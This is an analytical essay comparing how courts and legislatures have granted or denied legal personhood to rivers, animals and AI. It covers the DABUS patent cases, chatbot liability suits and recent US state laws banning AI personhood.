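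A jute mill with a jetty in the river appealed against the 2019 ruling, and in February 2020 the Supreme Court of Bangladesh narrowed it. In *Nishat Jute Mills Limited v. Human Rights and Peace for Bangladesh* (2020), the court held that the High Court could not declare the "polluter pays" principle part of the law, because making law was "absolutely within the domain of the Parliament." It also reduced a ban on bank loans for alleged river-grabbers to a suggestion. But it ordered the factories off the riverbank and did not set aside the declaration that rivers are persons. Margil, in *Bangladesh Supreme Court Upholds Rights of Rivers*, reads this as an endorsement. The court at least tolerated the declaration, since a later Supreme Court judgment still described the 2019 ruling as recognising the personhood of all rivers. It is odd that the judges left an ordinary principle of environmental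 law to Parliament but let the creation of hundreds of legal persons stand.

In all three countries, people went to court to stop pollution or building, and judges also gave the river legal status because officials had not done their jobs. A court could likewise give AI legal status in a case about something else. But the judges would need a similar reason, and an order to the developer would usually be enough to solve the problem.

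### A constitution and a city charter

Ecuador acted before any of these countries. An elected assembly wrote a new constitution in 2007 and 2008, and voters approved it in a referendum. Article 71 gives nature the right to respect for its existence, and lets anyone ask the authorities to enforce that right. In 2011 two landowners used these rights to sue the provincial government of Loja, which had widened a road and let the rubble fall into the Vilcabamba River. The provincial court ruled in the river's favour and ordered repairs, which the government was slow to carry out.

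The judges in that case were applying a right that the assembly had already created. The ruling therefore does not show a court acting first, though it is often described as the first court victory for the rights of nature.

In August 2014 the city of Toledo, Ohio, told residents not to drink the tap water because of a toxic substance from polluted Lake Erie. Some residents responded by campaigning for a Lake Erie Bill of Rights. They gathered more than ten thousand signatures, and the measure passed in a special election in February 2019 with about 60% of the 16,215 votes cast. The measure gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", which any resident could enforce in court.

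A farm business sued the next day. Both sides agreed to an injunction that kept the measure from taking effect during the case, so nobody ever enforced it. In February 2020 the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio struck down the whole measure in *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020), adding, "This is not a close call." Judge Jack Zouhary ruled mainly that a city could not override state law on a lake that borders four states and two countries, and that the rights were so vague that nobody could tell whether catching fish or pulling up weeds violated them.

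Spain's law uses almost the same words. It gives the Mar Menor the right to exist as an ecosystem and to evolve naturally, and Vox also complained that this was too vague. The Spanish court did not see this as a problem, because the law created no offences of its own and left judges to find the penalty in existing criminal, civil and environmental law. Toledo's law set the maximum fine for violating rights it had not defined. A law giving AI systems a broad right, such as a right not to suffer, would face the same difficulty as Toledo's if it punished violations directly.

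### Speed

The table dates each demand from the earliest clear step toward the status or the lawsuit that produced it. For the Whanganui, it uses the 1870s.

| Case | Route | Demand to recognition | Years | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | Constitution | 2007–2008 | 1 | In force |
| Whanganui | Statute | 1870s–2017 | About 140 | In force |
| Mar Menor | Statute | 2020–2022 | 2 | Upheld 7–5 in 2024 |
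| Atrato | Constitutional court | 2015–2016 | Under 2 | In force, partly carried out |
| Ganges and Yamuna | State high court | 2014–2017 | 2–3 | Stayed after 109 days |
| Bangladesh's rivers | High court | 2016–2019 | Just over 2 | Cut back in 2020 |
| Lake Erie | City ballot | 2014–2019 | 4½ | Struck down in 2020 |

Courts look faster than legislatures only if the Whanganui is treated as the typical legislative case. Spain's Parliament took about as long as the courts did. The Whanganui figure is also counted from the 1870s, when the iwi were not asking for legal personhood. The act came two years and seven months after the 2014 deed.

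The court times would be longer if they too were counted from the first grievance. The campaigners in Bangladesh had already brought a case about the Turag and other rivers in 2009, so their wait could count as ten years. Political demands build up gradually and have no recorded start like a lawsuit's filing date, which is enough to make litigation look quick.

The table also leaves out attempts that failed. The Whanganui iwi spent 24 years in court without winning the riverbed. In 2017 an environmental group sued Colorado in the name of the Colorado River and withdrew the suit within three months, after the state's lawyers threatened to seek penalties. Without the failures, forecasters can't work out how often each route succeeds, which is what they most need to know.

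Whether a court or a legislature was first to make a river a legal person depends on how the question is worded. Suppose someone had asked in 2013 which would be first to do so for a particular river, without relying on an existing constitutional right. The answer would have been a court, because Colombia's Atrato ruling came four months before New Zealand's legislature made the Whanganui a legal person. But New Zealand's government had signed its deed for the Whanganui two years before that ruling. If the question had included forests, the answer would have been a legislature, because New Zealand made Te Urewera, a former national park, a legal person in 2014. A legislature would also have been first if the river had to own property, since the Whanganui owns part of its bed and the Colombian ruling gave the Atrato no land. The answer to a forecasting question about AI could easily depend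 on its wording in the same way.

### Durability

Statutes have lasted better than court rulings in this group, but an institution's rank seems to matter more than whether it is a court or a legislature. Ecuador's constitution, the two parliaments' acts and the decision of Colombia's top constitutional court are all still in force. The other three recognitions came from two high courts and a city, and higher authorities suspended, narrowed or struck down each of them within thirteen months.

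If rank made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three troubled cases were the three lower-ranking ones. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was found only after the results were known, and "trouble" ranges from a trimmed ruling in Bangladesh to a complete defeat in Ohio. The pattern by branch of government is weaker, since two of the three court rulings ran into trouble, compared with one of the four other recognitions. Peru's Marañón River, which is not in the table, is a counterexample. A local court recognised the river's rights in March 2024, and an appeal court upheld the ruling later that year.

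Each recognition makes the next easier to defend. Spain's Constitutional Court, for example, listed Ecuador's constitution, New Zealand's acts and several other foreign laws to show that the idea was established. The first recognition of AI might therefore come slowly and later ones quickly, even in countries with very different laws.

These river cases are a reason for some scepticism about the first AI ruling that makes headlines. If only final judgments counted, the Ganges ruling would not have counted in July 2017, and Bangladesh's date would move from 2019 to 2020. Toledo's measure would not count, because it came from a city.

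A legal status can also remain in force and have little effect. In *The Atrato River Was Given Rights*, published in 2026, Meira, who writes for a group that campaigns for such rights, found that illegal mining and mercury pollution had continued for ten years after the judgment. Colombia had appointed guardians and written restoration plans, but the court could not supply a budget or remove the armed groups that operate in parts of the basin. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, which tracks these laws, funding came with the national development plan of 2023, and legislators introduced a bill that August to put the river's status into a statute. Meira now worries about Abelardo de la Espriella, who won the presidency in June 2026 after promising more oil and gas production. A president can withhold the money needed to carry out the Atrato judgment, even though he cannot repeal it.

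New Zealand's recognition has become routine. Parliament made the mountain Taranaki and its surrounding peaks a legal person in January 2025, as part of another settlement with Māori. In July 2026 it updated the Whanganui act while making minor changes to laws on farming and outdoor access. A separate *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, which would settle claims over land, includes a clause for plots that overlap the part of the riverbed the river owns. Officials now treat the river in their planning as they would any neighbouring landowner. Ecuador's article 71 faced a larger risk in November 2025, when the government asked voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution, but they refused and the article remains in force.

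### Who speaks, and who pays

A river cannot instruct a lawyer, so every legal recognition had to specify who would speak for it. New Zealand chose two people from opposing sides. India and Bangladesh chose officials, though India's did not want the job. Spain and Toledo let anyone sue, which avoids a guardian with mixed loyalties but lets strangers with very different aims claim to represent the same body of water.

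Liability partly explains why New Zealand's river law has proved more durable than the Indian ruling. A legal person that can sue can usually also be sued, and the Indian judges gave the Ganges both rights and liabilities without saying who would pay for flood damage. Uttarakhand's officials appealed because they saw this danger. New Zealand's Parliament had already protected the river's two representatives from liability, provided money and made their office an audited public body. A judge who appoints a guardian cannot easily add those provisions.

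An AI with legal personhood would need such provisions more than a river does. If a court made a developer the guardian of its own system, the developer would have the same reason to appeal as Uttarakhand had. Under an alternative based on New Zealand's pairing, the developer could nominate one representative and a public body the other.

River guardianship would settle who speaks for an AI system, but it would leave a gap because it was never meant to supervise a legal person that acts by itself. Baeyaert points out that people or institutions direct what a river does as a legal person, while an AI system can produce results that its designers did not foresee. The Whanganui enters a contract only when its two representatives sign it, but an AI agent could make thousands of trades before its representatives reviewed any of them.

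### What moved each institution, and whether AI has it

New Zealand's Parliament made the river a legal person as part of a settlement with the iwi, who had pressed their claim for well over a century after the Crown breached the Treaty of Waitangi. No community has a similar claim concerning AI systems. Somebody may one day regard a particular system as an ancestor or a sacred being, but a government would not owe that person redress for past wrongs.

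The Colombian judges relied in each case on a constitutional right that ultimately belonged to human beings. The Spanish court defended its Parliament's law with the same reasoning, saying that people can live in dignity only in a healthy natural environment, so protecting the lagoon protects them. A similar argument for AI would have to show that some human right depends on the system having rights of its own. Salib and Goldstein's claim that AI rights would make humans safer takes this form, but it rests on a prediction about future systems, while the communities on the Atrato could point to mercury in their water. The Indian judges drew on religious custom, which is even further from anything AI has now.

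A ballot campaign is the only one of these causes that AI's supporters could copy soon. Campaigners in Spain started by collecting signatures and only later needed a majority in Parliament, and those in Toledo needed fewer than ten thousand votes. People attached to a chatbot might sign a petition for it. But people who fear AI could use the same procedure to prohibit AI personhood, and there may well be more of them.

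Opponents mattered as much as supporters. A jute mill, a farm business and a state government led the challenges in Bangladesh, Ohio and India, and each had something to lose from the new rights. The miners on the Atrato had even more to lose, but they were mining illegally, which made it hard for them to complain to a court. AI companies would be in a good position to sue. Some might welcome a status that limited their own liability, but they would probably fight one that stopped them from retraining or deleting their systems.

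Ohio's legislature acted before the federal judge ruled. In July 2019, five months after Toledo's vote, it added a section to the state budget that denies nature and ecosystems standing in the state's main trial courts and bars people from suing on nature's behalf. The section, *Standing of Nature or Ecosystem* in the Ohio Revised Code (2022), took effect that October, four months before the ruling. In *Budget Halts Enforcement of Lake Erie Bill of Rights*, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association told its members that it had helped secure the budget amendment.

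Lake Erie's recognition came before the prohibition, but some legislatures have started with the prohibition for AI. The first was Idaho, whose 2022 law denies personhood to both nature and AI. No AI had legal personhood in Idaho at the time, and no campaign as large as Toledo's had asked for it.

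## Whether a lawsuit can win status for an AI

Idaho's legislators could deny AI personhood without waiting for anyone to claim it, but a court has to wait for a lawsuit. The argument that courts will go first therefore depends on someone bringing a claim that a judge can't settle without deciding an AI system's legal status.

Stephen Thaler has come closest to winning legal status for an AI in court. With a legal team that included the law professor Ryan Abbott, he brought test cases over patent offices' refusals to name his system DABUS as an inventor and the US Copyright Office's refusal to register an AI-generated picture. For years, these cases went well enough to keep the question open.

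### The judge who said yes

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Jonathan Beach held that an AI system could be an inventor. The Patents Act did not define "inventor", and Beach treated it as an agent noun, like "dishwasher", which can mean a person or a machine. He reasoned that if the law accepted only human inventors, nobody could patent an invention that no human had devised, which would defeat the act's aim of promoting innovation. *Australian appeal court denies AI inventor status*, by the law firm Davies Collison Cave, described his court as the first and only one in the world to reach this conclusion.

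DABUS would have gained very little from the ruling. Beach held that only a human being or another legal person could apply for or own a patent. In his view, Thaler owned what DABUS produced, much as a farmer owns the young of his animals. The ruling gave DABUS functional status as an inventor but left it as Thaler's property.

Justice Beach's ruling that an AI could be an inventor lasted eight and a half months. Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously reversed it on appeal in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). Under the Patents Act, a patent can go only to the inventor or to someone whose right comes from the inventor. A machine has no legal identity, so it has no right to pass on, and the judges concluded that an inventor must be a human being. They also thought Beach had decided what would make good policy and then read it into the act.

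The appeal judges wanted someone to consider "with some urgency" whether the law should recognise AI inventors, and whether the patent would then belong to the owner of the machine, the developer of the software or the person who supplied the data. But they did not think a court should settle these questions. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal that November. Since Beach's ruling never became final, it does not meet the criterion for functional status.

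### The same answer elsewhere

Thaler lost more quickly in the United States. In the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), Judge Leonard Stark declined to "ponder these metaphysical matters", including the rights of AI systems, because the wording of the US Patent Act was enough to decide the case. Since 2011 the act has defined an inventor as an "individual". The Supreme Court had held that this word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" but never as "itself". Thaler pointed out that South Africa had granted him a patent, but Stark replied that South Africa's patent office had not been interpreting the US statute.

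In Britain, Thaler won partial support from one judge in the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Birss agreed that a machine could not be an inventor, but thought the patent office should not reject an application because of an honest answer on a form. His two colleagues disagreed with him about the rejection, and Thaler lost. He appealed again, and the UK Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to none in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023).

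Thaler also argued there that he owned DABUS's inventions even if DABUS could not be an inventor, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Lord Kitchin answered that this rule covers physical things that come from other physical things, not an idea for a food container. He adopted the statement of a judge in the court below that if Parliament wanted patents for machines' inventions, "the 1977 Act will have to be amended."

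The copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (D.C. Circuit, 2025), concerned a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, for which Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" as the only author. Judge Patricia Millett considered whether "author" in the Copyright Act could mean a machine. She pointed to its provisions that copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, that some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children, that the owner must sign any transfer, and that joint authors must intend to combine their work. She conceded that no single provision was decisive, since a childless author is still an author, but thought that together they made sense only for human beings.

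Millett acknowledged that copyright had expanded to cover photographs, sound recordings and computer programs, but wrote that this had happened "at Congress's direction", not because courts gave settled words new meanings. She allowed that Congress might have to revisit the matter if people ever built machines that responded to incentives as human authors do.

On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal sets no precedent. The justices could still take up human authorship in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

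Across these four sets of proceedings, 23 trial and appeal judges considered whether an AI system could be an inventor or author, and only Beach said yes. Their opinions were not independent, because they were reading similar statutes and some had read one another's rulings. Still, it is hard to imagine much better conditions for a test case, because Thaler had experienced lawyers and, in the patent cases, the authorities did not dispute his claim that DABUS had made the inventions by itself.

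### What nobody asked the judges to decide

None of these courts ruled on whether an AI system could be a legal person. They interpreted the words "inventor" and "author", and neither word means the same as "person". The Federal Circuit cited earlier decisions that companies cannot be inventors either, although companies are legal persons. Conversely, the D.C. Circuit noted that married women in the nineteenth century could count as authors even where the law forbade them to own the copyright in their books.

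Thaler also never argued that DABUS was a person. In Australia, both sides agreed as a fact, for the purposes of the case, that it was not one. Lord Kitchin wrote that DABUS is "not a person at all, let alone a natural person", and added that he did not understand Thaler to suggest otherwise.

In that sentence Kitchin was stating something both sides accepted, so the better reading is that the court assumed the point and did not decide it. The sentence could still be counted as a denial of personhood, because it appears in a final judgment of a country's highest court and Kitchin also wrote more generally that a machine is not a person. Either way, a legislature was first, because Idaho's statute came more than a year earlier.

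Thaler lost partly because he insisted that the machine alone was the inventor or author. Kitchin said that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed an application that named Thaler as the inventor and explained that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. In the American copyright case, Thaler eventually argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he raised the argument too late for the court to consider.

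Companies that use AI in research already name human inventors, so few of them have a reason to bring a similar lawsuit. The question could still come up if a company accused of copying a competitor's patented drug argued that the patent is invalid because software, not the named scientist, invented the drug. A judge would then have to decide how much the software had done. But even if the argument succeeded, the court would invalidate the patent without giving the software any legal status.

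### Why an AI system cannot sue for itself

Thaler was the plaintiff in all these cases, and he wanted the patents and the copyright for himself. An AI system suing on its own behalf would have trouble starting a case. It would need the legal capacity to be a party to a lawsuit, which people and companies have and objects do not. It would also need standing, which in American federal courts means an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The federal rules also require a signature from a lawyer or from the party personally, so a complaint that a chatbot wrote and emailed to the court would not proceed.

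An adult can sue on a child's behalf. In 2015 the animal-rights group PETA tried to do the same for Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia who had taken photographs of himself with a photographer's camera. PETA claimed that Naruto owned the copyright to the photographs.

In 2018 the federal appeals court in California ruled against the monkey Naruto because the Copyright Act does not plainly authorise animals to sue. An earlier decision about whales and dolphins had obliged the judges to accept that an animal could have standing under the Constitution. On this reasoning, Congress could let animals sue by clearly saying so in a statute. It could perhaps do the same for AI systems, although a system would first have to show that it could suffer an injury.

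PETA had meanwhile settled with the photographer, who agreed to give a quarter of his future income from the pictures to charities that protect macaques. PETA then tried to drop the appeal. The judges refused, and criticised PETA for putting its own interests ahead of those of the monkey it was supposed to represent. They doubted that PETA had ever had a close enough relationship with Naruto to speak for him.

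That problem would be worse for an AI system. The obvious candidates to represent it are the developer, whose interests may conflict with the system's, and a devoted user, who knows it from only one conversation. Unlike Naruto, the system could speak for itself, but the developer's training shaped what it says, and another copy of the same model might say something else.

The Oregon Court of Appeals set a stricter rule in 2022, in a case about a horse named Justice. His owner had badly neglected him, and he sued her through a human guardian for the cost of his future care. The court held that only human beings and entities that a legislature has created can sue. If other courts adopt that rule, an AI system could not first become a legal person by suing, because it would already have to be one to sue.

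### Two elephants' cases, a chimpanzee and a monkey

Animal advocates have tried to get around these rules with *habeas corpus*, a procedure that makes a jailer justify a prisoner's detention to a judge. Someone else can file the petition for the prisoner, which is especially useful for anyone who cannot hire a lawyer. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, filed a petition for Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo in New York, asking a court to send her to a sanctuary.

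In June 2022, New York's highest court voted five to two to deny *habeas corpus* to Happy, an elephant. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that *habeas corpus* protects the liberty of human beings, however intelligent an elephant may be. The majority worried about the consequences for pets, farming and medical research, and thought any change in the law should come from the legislature. It also observed that Happy's lawyers wanted her moved from one kind of confinement to another, not set free.

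The two dissenters, Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, thought their colleagues had misread the history. Judges had used the procedure to free enslaved people when the law treated them as property. In their view, a court can ask whether someone's confinement is unjust without first finding that they are already a full legal person.

The same group brought a case in Colorado for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs, but no judge on the state's Supreme Court agreed with the dissenters. In January 2025 the court ruled unanimously that the state's *habeas corpus* statute covers only persons and that an elephant is not one, no matter how sophisticated its mind. The elephants therefore had no standing, and the court had no power to consider how they lived.

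Lawsuits on behalf of two animals in South America were more successful. Cecilia, a chimpanzee, was living alone in a concrete enclosure in Mendoza, Argentina, after her companions died. In November 2016, Judge María Alejandra Mauricio declared her a non-human legal person and ordered the zoo to send her to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived in April 2017.

A librarian in Ecuador kept a woolly monkey named Estrellita at home for eighteen years. Officials seized the monkey in 2019 and sent her to a zoo, where she died within a month. The librarian, who did not yet know Estrellita had died, filed a *habeas corpus* petition to get her back. In January 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court held, by seven votes to two, that wild animals have rights of their own, and that both the librarian and the officials had violated Estrellita's rights.

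The South American judges had more law to rely on. Ecuador's constitution already gave rights to nature, and the court decided that these extend to individual wild animals. Argentina's constitution gives people a right to a healthy environment and requires the authorities to protect the country's natural heritage. Mauricio relied on these provisions, and used *habeas corpus* because Argentine law offered no other procedure for a caged animal. The American judges had no constitutional text about nature, only a procedure for "persons".

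The remedies mattered too. Mauricio had to decide the future of only one chimpanzee, and a sanctuary was ready to take her. It was too late to help Estrellita, the monkey in the Ecuadorian case, so the court ordered officials to write better rules and told legislators to debate an animal rights law. New York's majority, by contrast, was thinking about every animal in the state.

An AI system would be in a weaker position than any of these animals. It is not part of nature, so the constitutional provisions that helped Cecilia and Estrellita would not apply. Experts would disagree in court about whether the system feels anything, while nobody seriously doubts that an elephant can suffer. A ruling in favour of one copy of a popular model could affect millions of others, which is the New York majority's worry on a larger scale. It is also unclear what the judge would order, since an elephant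 can move to a sanctuary but copying a model to someone else's computers would leave the original where it was.

If somebody files such a petition anyway, the court will most likely rule expressly that an AI system is not a person. That ruling, once final, would meet the criterion for denial. The elephant cases therefore support the view that courts will go first, but mostly in places where no legislature has already denied AI personhood, and they suggest that the plaintiffs would lose.

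### When a chatbot gets it wrong

Judges rule on AI much more often when it has hurt someone or cost them money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket at once and apply for the discount within ninety days. But Air Canada did not allow claims after the journey, and it refused to pay.

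Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but lawyers around the world have cited this one.

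Moffatt's case shows that a company has a motive to argue that an AI system is independent when the company would otherwise have to pay. Judges have little sympathy for a company in that position. A defendant could raise the argument in almost any lawsuit about AI, so judges will have many chances to consider it and good reason to reject it each time.

A federal judge in California rejected a similar attempt to avoid liability in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than a hundred jobs without success, claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. Judge Rita Lin let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated hiring decisions to it. Although she thought discrimination law would lose much of its force if it treated decisions by software differently from decisions by people, she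 treated the company, not the software, as the agent.

In the best-known American case, filed in Florida, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She argued that the service was a defective product. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called this a "punt". The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, complained that her analysis was cursory.

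In the case, which The Star reported in *In lawsuit over teen's death* (2025), the company relied largely on its users' right to receive speech. The chatbot claimed no rights of its own, although the article's full headline suggests it did. People can hold the right to receive speech even if the chatbot is only a product, so a later court could decide that chatbot output is protected speech without giving the chatbot any status.

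No appeal court will review Conway's ruling, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech. Settlements are a general weakness of the courts-first view, because the cases with the most sympathetic plaintiffs are the ones a company most wants to end before a judge writes anything binding.

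### Telling secrets to software

In 2026 a different kind of dispute required American judges to decide what a chatbot is in law. Bradley Heppner, a businessman accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's Claude to work out his defence before his arrest. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers argued that they were confidential, like a conversation with a lawyer.

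In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the notes Heppner had shared with Claude. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer but a "third party", and that Anthropic's privacy policy warned users that the company might pass their data to others. But he added that if Heppner's lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. Courts already extend confidentiality to accountants who help a lawyer understand a client's affairs.

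On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case. The plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare, and the other side wanted to see the material. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, Patti held that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one did not amount to showing the material to an opponent. The law firm Jones Walker reports that a Texas business court followed him in June and that a New York judge took a similar view the next day.

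Patti's phrase comes from an order about which documents one side had to hand over, and it is not a final judgment on what AI systems are, although it sounds like a denial of personhood. Rakoff's remark about a lawyer's agent matters more for a forecast. If a court adopted it in a final judgment, an AI system would be filling a role that normally belongs to a person, which could meet the criterion for functional status. But the remark was an aside about facts that were not before him, and Patti's approach gives courts less need to adopt it, because a judge can keep people's preparations private by treating the chatbot as a tool, like a word processor.

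Courts already give AI a legal status in the broad sense. They treat it as a tool when someone works with it and, at least provisionally, as a product when its design hurts someone. They have refused to recognize it as an inventor or an author, and have left open whether its output is speech. None of these rulings meets any of the four criteria, and no plaintiff in these cases claimed that an AI system was a person.

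## State laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho's ban on AI personhood took effect on 1 July 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since passed their own laws. A legislature was therefore the first institution to deny AI personhood. These laws also affect whether a court or a legislature might be first to grant it, since they could stop a judge from doing so.

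### Two ways to write a denial

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) follows the Idaho bill through its hearings. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, first proposed to deny personhood to "animals", which include human beings, and to inanimate objects, which arguably include companies. Within a week she redrafted it to specify nonhuman animals and protect the status of existing companies. The new draft became HB 720, under which AI, nature, nonhuman animals and objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The House passed it 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on 31 March 2022.

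North Dakota's 2023 bill would originally have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies as well as to AI, animals and nature. Legislators removed the ban and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Liebman does not count this as a ban, because it defines a word and doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023), however, describes it as barring AI from legal personhood.

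Utah's 2024 act is the most explicit. Under it, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of eleven things, including AI, land, weather and "an astronomical object". The act defines governmental entities to include courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature. It passed the House by 58 to 11 and the Senate by 19 to 6, and the governor signed it on 20 March 2024.

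Like North Dakota before it, Tennessee excluded AI from the definition of "person" in its state code. The act also excludes "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine", according to the official summary reproduced by the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. The sponsors filed the bill in February 2025, and it sat in a House subcommittee for a year. The Senate passed it 26 to 6 on 6 April 2026 and the House passed it 93 to 2 on 8 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). It became law later that month. The original version was to take effect immediately, according to BillTrack50.

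Idaho's and Utah's laws clearly meet the criterion for denying personhood. The two definitions probably do too, though someone could object that they only define a word for state statutes. The date of the first denial is the same whether or not they count.

### From farm animals to chatbots

AI was an afterthought in the first of these laws. Nichols told a Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that farm animals would get rights. She admitted that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for anything nonhuman, and called her bill "proactive". Her only example about machines was a brothel that a company had planned to open in Houston. She claimed that its robots were about to receive workers' rights, but Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this. Houston's city council had banned the business. Senator James Patrick's remark, "I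 love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count", was the closest the floor debate came to discussing AI.

Representative Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's bill, talked about a river in Brazil, dairy cows and Happy, the elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Opponents who testified were also mainly concerned about nature, especially the shrinking Great Salt Lake. North Dakota was an exception, and Bloomberg Law traces the state's law to a fear that digital systems would replace human government.

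Since 2025, most new bills have targeted AI directly, a change Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola describe in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. Wisconsin's AB 959 would also have denied them every other legal right and responsibility. Oklahoma's HB 3546 passed the state House 94 to 2 in March 2026.

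Opposition to legal rights for nature still motivates at least one of these bills. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, state legislator Hunter Abell introduced a bill against nonhuman personhood and called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Tony Rost recounts this in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, and notes that the bill grouped AI with atmospheric gases and weather.

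Bills about AI alone also seem to attract wider support, possibly because some legislators who would protect a river see no reason to protect a chatbot. In Idaho and Utah the votes split largely along party lines, with Republicans in favour. The majorities of 93 to 2 in Tennessee and 94 to 2 in Oklahoma required Democratic votes, and James identifies Adrielle Camuel, who announced Kentucky's bill, as a Democrat.

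By September 2026, legislators in twelve states had introduced such bills, but only four had become law. Lawmakers in Oklahoma, Missouri and Wisconsin had finished their regular business by the end of May, so sponsors there will have to introduce new bills in 2027. Ohio's HB 469 will lapse unless it passes before the state's two-year legislative term ends in December. Kentucky's legislature meets in January.

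These twelve decisions are not independent. According to Rost, the bills in Washington and South Carolina, and one of those in Missouri, copy Utah's eleven categories and its definitions. Missouri's *HB 1462*, from 2025, would bar the state from recognising consciousness "or similar traits of living beings" in any AI system, and Ohio's HB 469 contains the same phrase. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a longer study of the bills, found ample evidence of coordination across state lines and almost no organised opposition. Copying makes a bill easy to introduce, so the number of bills is a poor measure of how much legislators care. The number that pass is a better measure, and Tennessee's is the only one to have passed since 2024.

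### What the sponsors hope to achieve

Several sponsors give religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, chairs the state House's technology committee (Pluribus News, *States want to clarify*). He cites *imago dei*, the doctrine that only human beings bear God's image, and has told reporters that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. Senator Mark Pody of Tennessee said he wanted to separate AI from "God-created life" (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

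This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the fact that all these states treat companies as persons. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, interviewed Brooks and corresponded with Nichols. She concludes that legislators in Idaho and Utah, where the law also treats embryos as people in some contexts, used human genetics as the test of personhood. A company would fail that test, so both states had to allow an exception. Kalantry still agrees with the legislators that AI should not be a person, because she thinks personhood would make it harder to sue developers.

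Accountability is also the main concern of Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, he says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that the law must ensure "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI." This aim is sensible, since a developer could benefit greatly from a separate legal person that takes the blame and owns nothing. But a law denying AI personhood protects victims only against a status that AI doesn't have, and doesn't establish which of the people and companies involved has to pay.

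California tackled liability more directly with a law that, according to Kalantry, prevents defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. This removes an excuse that a company could otherwise try today, but leaves the question of personhood open. Michael Froomkin, a law professor in Miami, told SAN that it would also be useful to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules for the two are very different.

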